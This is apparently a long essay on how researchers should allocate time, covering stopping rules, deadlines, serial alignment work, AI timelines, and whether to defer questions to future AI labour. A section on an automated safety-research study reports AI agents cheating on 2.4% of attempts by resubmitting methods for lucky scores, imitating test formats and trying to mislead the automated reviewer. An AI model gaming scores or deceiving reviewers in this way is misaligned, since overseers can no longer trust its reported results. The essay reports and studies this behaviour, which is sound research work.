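Ganglmair and colleagues fitted a model much like the stopping rule above to 14,444 proposals, with revisions in place of hours. In their main estimate, 59% of proposals could reach consensus, and each revision of such a proposal had a 17% chance of reaching it. A failed revision was therefore fairly weak evidence against a proposal. After five revisions without consensus, the chance that a proposal could still reach it had fallen from 59% to 36%. Only 31% of the proposals that could reach consensus were published.

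The estimates can't show that the authors gave up too soon on the other 69%. Ganglmair and colleagues inferred the cost of a revision by assuming that authors continued whenever it was worthwhile. If authors were too impatient, their impatience would appear in the model as a high cost. The two main figures also vary with the method and the sample, from 32% to 75% for the share of good proposals and from 10% to 35% for the chance of consensus per revision. A good proposal here means one that people could agree on, whether or not it works.

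The study gives some support to seeking feedback early. Ganglmair and colleagues found that teams learned faster when their members were more experienced and when the community paid more attention to their proposal. This is a correlation, and the community may pay more attention to proposals that were already promising.

Pessimism can reduce gains more than overconfidence does, although the opposite happened in their simulations. In the earlier project, the prize is 400 and the true starting probability is 50%. Someone who puts that probability at 70% works for up to 195 hours and gains 31 on average, while someone who puts it at 30% stops after 25 hours and gains only 21. The pessimist gains less because she stops while the next hour is still worth far more than her other work.

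Laboratory experiments suggest that people stop too late more often than too early. *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (2020) confirmed earlier findings that people tend to delay abandoning a project. Long explains in *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* that participants were more likely to abandon a project promptly when a review showed that its value had dropped. But scheduling more reviews did not guarantee better results. This fits the earlier advice to review a risky project at a few fixed times, although participants knew much more about their project's value than most researchers do.

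### How laboratories divide their attempts

In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2022) examined how large laboratories divided their work among projects. The US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015 on laboratories that determined the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein was a project, and each experimental attempt at its structure was a trial. The data cover 335,553 projects and 961,260 trials, about 98% of which failed.

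The laboratories tried 71% of the projects only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. One failure can't have taught them much, because trials failed often on every project. But they had a vast supply of other proteins to try, which gave them a strong reason to stop early. McCardle and colleagues found that stopping early is best when new projects arrive quickly.

Zhuo found that a simple rule described the laboratories' choices well. The rule adds a bonus for exploration to each possible trial's expected value and selects the trials with the highest totals. The bonus is largest for a project that nobody has tried and shrinks with each trial, because later trials reveal less. The fitted rule assigned an average probability of being chosen of 70 to 84%, depending on the laboratory, to the trials that the four largest laboratories ran, and less than 0.5% to those they passed over.

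When Zhuo simulated the same laboratories as having no interest in exploration, they published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations. They kept returning to projects that already looked promising and missed easier ones they had never tried. The size of the loss depends on assumptions about how the untried proteins would have turned out. The simulation also compares some exploration with none, so a researcher who already tries new ideas can't use the result to decide whether to try more.

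Unlike her, the four largest laboratories also ran about 35 trials a day each, got a clear result from every trial, and could use past results to help predict the next ones. If an attempt takes her three months, she can't sample 71% of her ideas once. She can come closer by replacing full attempts with quick checks, which let her learn something about ten ideas in the time one full attempt would have taken.

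The laboratories' data also provide evidence on Wu's assumption that researchers can return to old projects without loss. Zhuo's rule fitted the laboratories' choices best when it let a project's appeal change with the time since its last trial. One possible reason is that knowledge about a project stays with the people who worked on it, and some of them had left.

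## Deadlines, serial steps and work that builds on itself

A returns curve shows how many hours go into a project, but not when someone works them. Suppose a researcher needs 20 hours to analyse a proposed law, and a committee votes on it on Friday. The analysis may be worth 100 if she does it this week and almost nothing if she does it next week. No single curve of value against hours can describe this project, because the value of the same 20 hours depends on when she works them.

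### Deadlines

In the earlier example of labeling transcripts, an extra hour normally brought the finish slightly closer. With a fixed deadline, the hour matters only if it lets the researcher finish in time.

She usually doesn't know exactly how long the work will take. Suppose the hours she needs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, and the work is worth 100 if she finishes in time. If she has 40 hours left, an extra hour raises her chance of finishing from 50% to 58%, so that hour is worth about 8. If she has 30 or 50 hours left, an extra hour is worth only about 1. Working late therefore helps mainly when she has a real chance of finishing on time but also a real chance of missing the deadline.

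Many deadlines are less final than a vote. If a similar conference takes place four months later, missing the first one delays her paper by four months but doesn't make it worthless.

The time left can also change which approach she should take. In *Aspiration, Inspiration and Perspiration*, Schneider and Wolf (2019) model a person with two routes to a solution. The creative route needs one breakthrough but may be impossible, while the diligent route needs two in sequence but always works eventually. Breakthroughs arrive at the same constant rate on any route that is possible, and every week of work reduces the person's payoff.

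Without a deadline, she would start with the creative route if it had more than a 50% chance of being possible, because it takes half as much work. Each week without success would lower that chance, and once it fell to 50%, she would switch to the diligent route for good.

If she had a deadline but gave up nothing by working, she would start with the diligent route, because an early first breakthrough leaves time for the second. If the first one still hadn't come near the end, she would switch to the creative route once her chance of completing one more step before the deadline had dropped to the chance that the creative route is possible. If the creative route has a 50% chance of being possible and a breakthrough takes 10 weeks on average, she should switch about 7 weeks before the deadline.

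When there is a deadline and work has a cost, the best plan can be to start on the creative route, switch to the diligent one and return to the creative one at the end. Schneider and Wolf call the last phase a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football. The table uses their model to show how many weeks someone should spend on each phase if she has no breakthrough. It assumes that she gives the creative route an 80% chance of being possible, a breakthrough takes 10 weeks on average, a solution is worth 100 and a week of work costs 1. If she gets the first breakthrough on the diligent route, she should stay on it.

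| Weeks until the deadline | Creative route at first | Diligent route | Creative route at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 26 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 52 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 104 | 14 | 83 | 7 |

With 26 weeks, this plan gives her a 78% chance of success, compared with 74% if she uses only the creative route and 73% if she uses only the diligent one. She could raise it to 79% by skipping the creative start, but she would lose the chance of a quick solution that saves her weeks of work.

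In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, a later version of the model, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) consider an entrepreneur who can push ahead with her initial idea or look for alternatives. They argue that the model explains "false starts", in which people try their first idea for a while and leave themselves too little time to develop a better one. A tighter deadline can help because it may lead her to look for alternatives sooner. In the table, too, a tighter deadline shortens the first creative phase, from 14 weeks to 5. Greater confidence in the initial idea can even lower her overall chance of success, because she starts looking for alternatives later.

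Carnehl and Schneider also show that she can't compare only what each task is worth now, because the value of finding an alternative falls as the deadline approaches, even while she works on something else. An hour of searching is therefore worth less if she postpones it.

Neither paper tests the model on data. Schneider and Wolf predict, for example, that academics on a fixed tenure clock do their most original work early on and again shortly before the decision. Like the earlier model of make-or-break tasks, this one assumes that people know how fast they can expect to progress. But a researcher can use its main lesson without exact numbers. When there is no longer time to finish a reliable plan, even a poor long shot is a better use of the remaining weeks.

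### Waiting time

Some steps take the same amount of calendar time however many hours a researcher works. Suppose she has a report due on Friday evening and works from nine to five. She needs 2 hours to set up a 72-hour training run, 5 hours to analyse the results and 25 hours to write. If she starts the run on Monday morning, she can write while it runs and finish everything by Thursday evening. If she writes first, she can't start the run until noon on Thursday, and the results arrive on Sunday.

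Both schedules contain the same 32 hours of work. If each hour of writing adds something immediately, the marginal-hour rule leads her to the wrong schedule, because setting up the run yields nothing on the first day.

If several tasks each consist of some work followed by a wait, a researcher will finish soonest by starting with the task that has the longest wait. Of any two tasks, the one she does second can't begin its wait until she has done the work for both, so it should be the one with the shorter wait.

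In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, an entrepreneur finishes her work and then has to wait an uncertain time for an investor, and the project pays off only if the wait ends before the deadline. They show that such a wait affects the best plan in the same way as another step of work. If a journal takes 10 weeks on average to review a paper, with the same chance of a decision each week, a paper submitted 10 weeks before a deadline has a 63% chance of a decision in time, and one submitted 5 weeks before has a 39% chance.

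Building a coalition or an institution can take years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on the timing of work on AI, gives several examples, including outreach to school and university students, support for junior politicians who may later reach more influential offices, and building an AI safety community in China. More staff may improve the chance that these efforts succeed, but a student still needs years to become an experienced researcher.

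### Serial and parallel research

Research itself may need steps that people can't hurry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument about AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help, so four people working in parallel would still need 25 years.

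If very capable AI is 26 years away and alignment needs work that takes 25 years, there is one year to spare. Suppose some research completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but also brings AI forward by two years. Alignment then fails, because only 24 years remain.

Soares infers that serial research is the bottleneck. He therefore rejects the common argument that research that makes AI more capable is justified because it helps alignment even more. He is also sceptical of relying on many talented people to join the field once dangerous systems are close, because they would add many researcher-years but only a few calendar years would be left.

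Soares considers observing how current models behave to be mostly parallel, since many people can do it at once, and theoretical work to be more serial. The online thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, which looks for ways to split up such work, repeats his examples of Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He thinks this kind of work may require one person to rethink the basic concepts for years, and sometimes a new generation that has grown up with the old concepts.

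His conclusion depends heavily on how long the longest piece takes. If it took 15 years instead of 25, nine years would still be left over with AI arriving two years early, and completing the 900 parallel person-years would be a large gain. Nobody has measured how long the longest piece takes for alignment. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, lists serial work as one reason to start research early, but it is the one he is least certain of. He notes that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

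Researchers who replied to Soares raised other doubts. One asked how much a typical piece of research speeds up AI's arrival, since its other effects may matter more. Another pointed out that building AI may also require serial steps, and if those determine when AI arrives, speeding up the parallel work does little harm. A third argued that people may need to explore many directions in parallel to find out which serial problem is worth spending 25 years on. The disagreement is older than this exchange: *is ai safety research less parallelizable than ai research* attributes the claim that safety research is harder to do in parallel than AI research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reports that Paul Christiano appears to reject it.

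Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, can be hard to classify as serial or parallel. Once a good method exists, many people can apply it to different parts of a model. But one reply to Soares argued that finding a good way to analyse transformers, the design behind today's language models, was partly serial.

According to the same reply, some of this work had to wait for better models. People can interpret most of the features that a larger network learns from varied photographs, but not those that a small network learns from handwritten digits. More capable models may therefore let serial interpretability work start sooner but leave less time to finish it. Whether this helps overall depends on how much the start date and the deadline each move. Soares places much current alignment work somewhere between serial and parallel, so classifying the individual steps of a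 project is probably more useful than classifying a whole field.

### Hours that make later hours worth more

When a researcher learns a technique, builds a tool or trains a colleague, most of the benefit comes later. Suppose each month she spends this way raises her output in every later month by 5%. With 50 months left, she gives up one month's output and gains about 2.5 months' output over the other 49. With 10 months left, she gains only 0.45 months' output. Such work is therefore worthwhile until about 20 months remain.

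If these gains compound, her best plan is to spend the first 29 months building her skills and the last 21 producing. Her total output is then 86, compared with 50 if she produces from the start. But few skills would keep growing at 5% a month for more than two years, and the plan works only if she has the full 50 months.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that her work will stop being useful after 20 months and a 40% chance that it will stay useful for 50.

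| Months spent building up first | Output if she has 20 months | Output if she has 50 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 32 |
| 10 | 16 | 65 | 36 |
| 29 | 0 | 86 | 35 |

If she builds up for 29 months, she produces nothing in the more likely case. If she builds up for 10 months, she loses about 4 when time is short and gains about 15 when it isn't. The two plans have similar averages, and the 29-month plan would be slightly ahead at even odds. But she probably doesn't know the odds that precisely, and the 10-month plan does reasonably well on either date.

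Whole fields face the same choice. Ord suggests that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, although recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined. He also gives what he calls nearsightedness as a reason to delay specific research. The further away a problem is, the more likely people are to work on the wrong part of it or to do something that others would have done anyway. He guesses that research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or strategy could have ten times as much value.

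In 2014 Ord recommended that people working on existential risks put more effort into growth and strategy over the next decade, and leave more of the specific research for later. He accepted that some early research was needed to find out which risks are real and to attract other researchers. One commenter added that people learn things from doing research that they can't learn from planning it. The advice relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If the date is much closer, there is less time to benefit from growth.

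### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability. People who expect that to happen soon often say that others should plan for short timelines too, because the risk is higher and fewer people are prepared if AI advances that quickly. Forethought questions this by comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the impact a person can expect to have on a given timeline, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

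For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, this impact is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. In the note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities. They estimated each probability assuming that there is no takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
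|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is therefore worth about 1.3 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one according to Taylor, and about 1.5 times according to MacAskill. If someone thinks the two dates are equally likely and could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline, she would need to reduce it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, those required reductions double.

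The two ratios are similar even though Taylor's values are four to five times as high as MacAskill's. This similarity is weak support, because Taylor and MacAskill discussed the question together and most of the difference between the dates comes from the third and fourth rows. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his number in the fourth. They add that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 timeline ahead.

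Both also rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. The note gives Taylor's ratio of 2035 to 2045 as 1.93, but her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 listed, so the ratio would be about 1.75.

The note's advice depends on what a person has to offer. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be little time to train newcomers, so researchers who already know the field and can start today will be scarce. They may well reduce risk by enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in that scenario. New organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, but on the 2035 timeline a funder can increase spending gradually and may also be able to pay for AI labour to do safety research. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers focus on shorter timelines and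 funders on dates closer to 2035. For work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively suggests longer timelines, such as 2045.

This still leaves individuals a lot to decide. A reader of *What timelines to act on*, an essay on the same question, complained that it offers general considerations without matching specific actions to dates. Ord recommends that the field pursue a mixture of projects. In a 2026 interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, he agrees that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but he rejects the advice to choose only projects that will produce results soon.

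Researchers who prepare for 2027 can still use much of their experience if AI takes longer, while a programme for school students will have achieved little by 2027. But putting off the programme until the date is clearer would delay its benefits. If it takes ten years to produce experienced researchers, the field would have to start the programme in 2025 to benefit by 2035.

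## Research that AI may soon do more cheaply

The best time to do a task also depends on who could do it later and how much time and money that would take. If AI systems will be able to do it in an afternoon next year, a researcher who spends a month on it now gains only the use of the result until then. But AI help may come too late or be poor for her kind of question, and work she does today might make it more useful.

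### The case for postponing some questions

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 Forethought post, is about which questions in AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, can't be left for later. It argues that there are more open questions than researchers have time for, but that at some point AI labour and wider public attention will greatly enlarge the capacity to work on them. Research done today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI labour arrive sooner or work better. The post concludes that researchers should start with whatever people need to know before then, even if other questions ultimately matter more.

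The post puts the end of this early period a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. That delay gives the new capacity time to produce something, since one month at that rate equals more than eight years at today's. The post's "eyeballed guess" is that this will happen in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

Most fields contain questions of both kinds, as these examples from the post show.

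| Field | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Risks from misaligned systems that fall short of superintelligence | Plans for aligning a superintelligence that arrives in a world much like today's |
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Power | Which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads | Preventing coups that only very strong AI makes possible |
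| AI welfare | Which early decisions will be hard to reverse | How exactly companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them | What goals a misaligned system would need in order to accept a deal |

For later-stage topics, the post recommends assuming that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, beyond the topic being important and neglected. This changes the earlier argument for neglected problems, which estimated the value of an hour's work from past or current effort. If AI systems are about to do far more work on a question than people ever have, its neglect today is a poor guide to the value of another hour spent on it.

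The post still recommends a little work on questions that can wait, enough for a rough first answer, in case they turn out to be more urgent. It also gives high priority to developing basic concepts, such as better ways of thinking about alignment. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, in which case concepts that people work out now would stay useful for longer. Some of this work may also need to start early because it takes a long time and much of it can't be done in parallel.

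Waiting longer will always bring more and better AI labour, so a researcher choosing when to stop waiting also has to know when somebody will make the decision that her answer is meant to inform.

### The size of the discount

Ord, in a comment on the post, accepts its argument for any question that is certain to receive over 100 times as much work before people need the answer. But researchers are rarely certain of that. Suppose the later work arrives in time with probability *q* and otherwise never comes. With logarithmic returns, an hour today keeps its full value if the help doesn't come and about a hundredth of its value if it does. On average it keeps this share:

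(1 − *q*) + *q*/100

The share is close to 1 − *q* unless the help is almost certain.

| Chance of later help (*q*) | Share of value an hour keeps | How much better the question must otherwise be to compete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | – |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 times |
| 75% | 26% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

The last column compares the question with one that will get no later help. At *q* = 50%, a late-stage question is still the better choice if it would otherwise be worth more than twice as much as the other. Ord thinks it isn't that rare for the best project in one area to be twice as good as the best in another. He therefore discounts a question's value for the chance of later help rather than ruling the question out.

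The same discount applies to how a field should divide its effort. With logarithmic returns, the value of an hour on a question that has already had *z* hours of work is proportional to (1 − *q*)/*z*. As with a single researcher's hours, the best division makes this value equal across questions, so each question's hours are proportional to 1 − *q*. Suppose a field has 100 hours for three equally important and equally tractable questions, with *q* at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The questions get 62.5, 31.25 and 6.25 hours, a ratio of 1 to 0.5 to 0.1. Ord points out that this gives late-stage questions more work than the small hedge in the post.

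These proportions describe the hours of the whole field, so an individual researcher shouldn't copy them. If other people have already put 1,000 hours into each question, her next hour is worth twice as much on the first as on the second, and 100 hours of her work hardly change that. She should spend all 100 on the first unless she is more than twice as good at the second, so for her the discount works much like a filter after all. But if the third question has had only 50 hours of work, she should begin there, since her next hour is worth twice as much on it as on the first (0.1/50 versus 1/1,000).

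Ord was unsure how much depends on his assumption that the help is either overwhelming or absent. Suppose instead that later researchers are equally likely to do 0, 1, 10 or 100 times as much work on a question as people have done so far. An hour today then keeps all, a half, an eleventh or about a hundredth of its value, or 40% on average. Counting only the loss from the hundredfold case would give an estimate of 75%. Fairly modest later help can therefore reduce the value of today's work a good deal.

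### Planning for the case where help does not come

One co-author of the post agreed with Ord's mathematics but doubted that a flat discount was the best way to think about it. If today's work on a question matters mainly when AI help fails to arrive, a researcher should ask what the work would be worth in that case. Suppose an hour on a question seems to be worth 10 and *q* is 50%, so the flat discount gives 5. If people would rely much more on the researcher's answer without AI advice, the hour might be worth 20 in that case, or 10 after the discount. If things would be going so badly that nobody used the answer, the hour might be worth 2, or 1 after the discount. The co-author expected the future to go significantly worse without timely AI help, but was unsure whether people would have more or less influence over it.

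Ord accepted that this approach is technically correct. He found it fairly easy to follow within a project, because a researcher can write for readers who will have little AI advice, but harder when choosing between projects.

They also agreed that it could be important to affect whether the help arrives in time. An hour spent making AI systems better at strategic research, or getting the right people access to them, might raise the chance that it does. Suppose timely AI analysis of a question would be worth 1,000 and has a 50% chance of happening. An hour that raises that chance to 50.2% is then worth 2. An hour of direct work on the question that would be worth 3 without any later help is worth only about 1.5, because there is a 50% chance that AI will make it redundant.

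They disagreed about how high *q* can reasonably be. Ord finds it hard to go above 90%, because several things could prevent the analysis even if AI is very capable. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems. They may need the answer early, since new ideas take time to spread. AI may also become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. The post's author replied that some things people will eventually want to do are tremendously harder than others, so AI could do a great deal of analysis before anyone does the hardest ones. People before the industrial revolution, for example, might reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

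An hour of work is worth over five times as much when *q* is 90% as when it is 99%. Even if each of Ord's three obstacles has only a 5% chance of preventing the analysis, *q* is about 86%, assuming the obstacles are independent. The obstacles matter less the later people need the answer, so a *q* above 90% is easier to defend for research on how to divide distant galaxies than for research on a law that may pass in three years.

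### Unfinished work as a guide for AI

Ord's calculation assumes that human work becomes nearly worthless once AI takes over a question. Vladimir Nesov disputes this in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could help people direct later AI systems, because people can direct an AI better when they already understand the subject. Without such work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making, which may have no practical use for decades if only people work on it. He thinks the argument holds even if AI arrives soon.

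His point fits into the formula with one more number. Let *g* be the share of its value that an hour of today's work keeps when AI takes over the question. The hour then keeps

(1 − *q*) + *qg*

When *q* is 90%, this is 10% if the old work is useless, 19% if *g* is 0.1, and 55% if *g* is 0.5. The more confident someone is that help will come, the more she needs a good estimate of *g*.

Nobody has measured *g*. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term research ten times less useful. The commenter also suspected that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do, and warned that a mistaken theory could lead AI systems in the wrong direction, which would make *g* negative. If *q* is 90% and *g* is −0.2, the hour does more harm than good on average.

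Another objection was that AI companies' agents may never pursue a line of research if the companies' leaders don't respect it, so researchers would need to make the work credible as well as correct. Someone replied that outsiders can already use leading models on their own questions, and can continue to do so as long as one company keeps selling access. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, or to stop offering their best models to the public. If progress speeds up enough, models only 90 days behind the best ones could be much weaker.

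Some human work seems particularly likely to keep its value. One commenter's example was ageing research, which depends on data about very slow processes. An AI system could quickly analyse 20 years of measurements, but only if somebody had started collecting them 20 years earlier.

### Does AI labour add to human work or multiply it?

Suppose people have put 100 hours into a question when AI systems contribute work equivalent to 10,000 hours. If the two add up, the total is 10,100 hours, and one more human hour raises it by 0.01%. If AI systems instead multiply what people have already understood by 101, the total is still 10,100 hours, but one more human hour raises it by 1%, the same as without AI.

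With logarithmic returns, only the percentage increase matters, so the hour keeps its full value in the multiplicative model however much AI labour arrives, but only about a hundredth of it in the additive model. The argument for postponing questions relies on the additive model. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, which reported the claim about "crunch time", takes its title from these two models.

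Real projects probably include both work that at best adds to an AI system's findings and work that makes the system more useful. If a person and an AI system each search the same model for failures, together they find at most the sum of what each finds alone. But the AI system can't start searching until someone has worked out what counts as a failure, and a good definition makes all of its later work more useful.

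Even where the multiplicative model holds, a researcher can sometimes delay her part of the work. If an AI system could explain the literature to her next year and bring her to the same understanding in a tenth of the time, she should probably wait. She has a stronger reason to start now if the understanding takes years to develop, or if she needs it to judge the first AI results when they arrive.

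### Anthropic's study of automated safety researchers

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out largely at Anthropic, which sells AI. In the study, AI agents worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, the agents had a small open model to improve and several public tests to measure the fault.

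The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, began with a shared survey of the literature. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and the scoring system rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

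For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not been optimizing for. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced the fault in nearly all the automated audits, which simulate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents cost $128 over that time, not counting the processors, while eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200.

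This comparison favors the agents. They could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the people submitted an idea once and never saw its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault, and the highest of that many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

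Another experiment bears more directly on whether human guidance multiplies AI output. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced person's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas had no detectable benefit for this kind of problem.

But both groups of agents had read the same human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the sycophancy runs, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, down from 29.4%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The agents also mostly settled on one established approach for each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same earlier paper. These results partly support Nesov, since past human work clearly shaped what the agents tried. They support him less on theory far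 from any application, because the earlier work here was already practical.

People had also chosen the faults and built the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for the future, in which people decide how to measure a fault, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. As agents improve, it may therefore become more valuable to spend an hour building a good test for a fault nobody can yet measure, and less valuable to spend it thinking up another training method for sycophancy.

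Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because the final judge of cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on.

In a smaller trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, at most a hundredth of the number some published methods use. But the 65% comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for, and that audit covers only the same ten faults.

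### Checks from outside the company

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model on more open-ended work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can do all the engineering and still not produce research that experts accept.

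In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 also had a clear score to improve, but it cut training time by only about 1.5%. One likely reason is that it started from the 78th record in a public contest, after people had already found most of the easy gains. Anthropic's agents didn't start from such a record, so they probably had more easy gains left to find. An automatic score is therefore not enough to make AI labour a good substitute for human work, and it probably also matters how much of the easy work people have already done.

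### Which tasks, and how soon

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects automation to go best where people can check the work through experiments or formal proofs. He hopes that a large amount of such work would then help researchers safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. He also worries that broad automation could come too late, after AI progress has used up much of the time alignment research needed. A commenter on the essay suspected that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate, because companies can judge capability by revenue but can judge alignment only through human opinion, which may be wrong.

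*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong. This could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Extra AI labour on such tasks may make some human work redundant, but it may also create more work for the people who review the results.

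These arguments suggest that *q* is low for conceptual questions and high for measurable faults. They also point to a problem with postponing work on aligning superintelligence, which the post lists among its later-stage topics. Much of that research is conceptual, so the work for which the plan relies most on AI may be the last that AI can help with. The post partly allows for this by keeping conceptual work among its priorities.

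Forecasts of when AI will be able to do whole projects rely heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In spring 2026 the researcher David Demitri Africa started from a horizon of 14.5 hours, which one colleague considered an overestimate, and assumed that it would double every 129 days. That gives about 100 hours by April 2027, or about 48 hours if the horizon doubles only every 210 days. METR measures working time, so 100 hours is two and a half ordinary working weeks. Africa describes it as four to five days, which counts 24 hours in each day.

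These figures are hard to check. In May 2026 METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a model succeeds only half the time, somebody also has to check which of its results are right. And METR's tasks have answers that it can score, so the time horizon may be a poor guide to how well models do conceptual work. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan with that uncertainty in mind.

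A researcher can decide whether to delay a small project without forecasting the whole field. One commenter on Nesov's post recommended delaying projects that consist mainly of engineering until engineering becomes cheap. Suppose a tool would take her 40 hours to build today, and she thinks agents may cut this to 10 hours in six months. An hour of her other work is worth 1 unit, and having the tool is worth 4 units a month. If she waits and the agents improve as expected, she saves 30 units of time but loses 24 units from six months without the tool. If the chance of that improvement is only 50%, she saves 15 units on average and still loses 24, so she should build the tool now. She should wait only if the chance is above 80%. Since agents did all the engineering in both of Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, a chance that high may be a reasonable estimate for a tool. It would be much harder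 to defend for a question whose answer only an expert can judge.

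## Colleagues, rivals and bottlenecks

The value of a researcher's extra hour depends on what other people are doing, but the marginal-hour rule treats their effort as fixed. The hour may save her team from hiring someone, win her credit that a rival would have had, or complete a project that nine colleagues have already joined. It may also add one more result to a backlog that nobody has time to check.

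### Keeping colleagues informed

Habryka (2025) argues in *Increasing returns to effort are common* that most of the work at Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit he runs, has increasing returns. Lightcone is behind the online forum LessWrong, and he first wrote the post as a memo to his staff. One of his main reasons is that people have to spend time keeping one another informed, and he thinks this time grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

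His argument fits into a short formula. Suppose *n* people each work *h* hours a week, and each spends *c* hours on keeping up with every member of the team. Everyone then loses *cn* hours, and the team's useful hours are

*n*(*h* − *cn*)

If everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that on updates with each member, ten people produce 350 useful hours a week. Output peaks at 800 hours with 40 people, who spend half their time on updates. It falls to 600 hours with 60 people and to zero with 80.

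Long before that, new colleagues add far fewer useful hours than they work. The 21st member works 40 hours but spends 10.5 of them on updates, and the other 20 each spend half an hour on her, so she adds 19.5 useful hours. The existing 20 could add slightly more by each working one extra hour. When the alternative is hiring, an extra hour from an existing member is worth about two from a newcomer.

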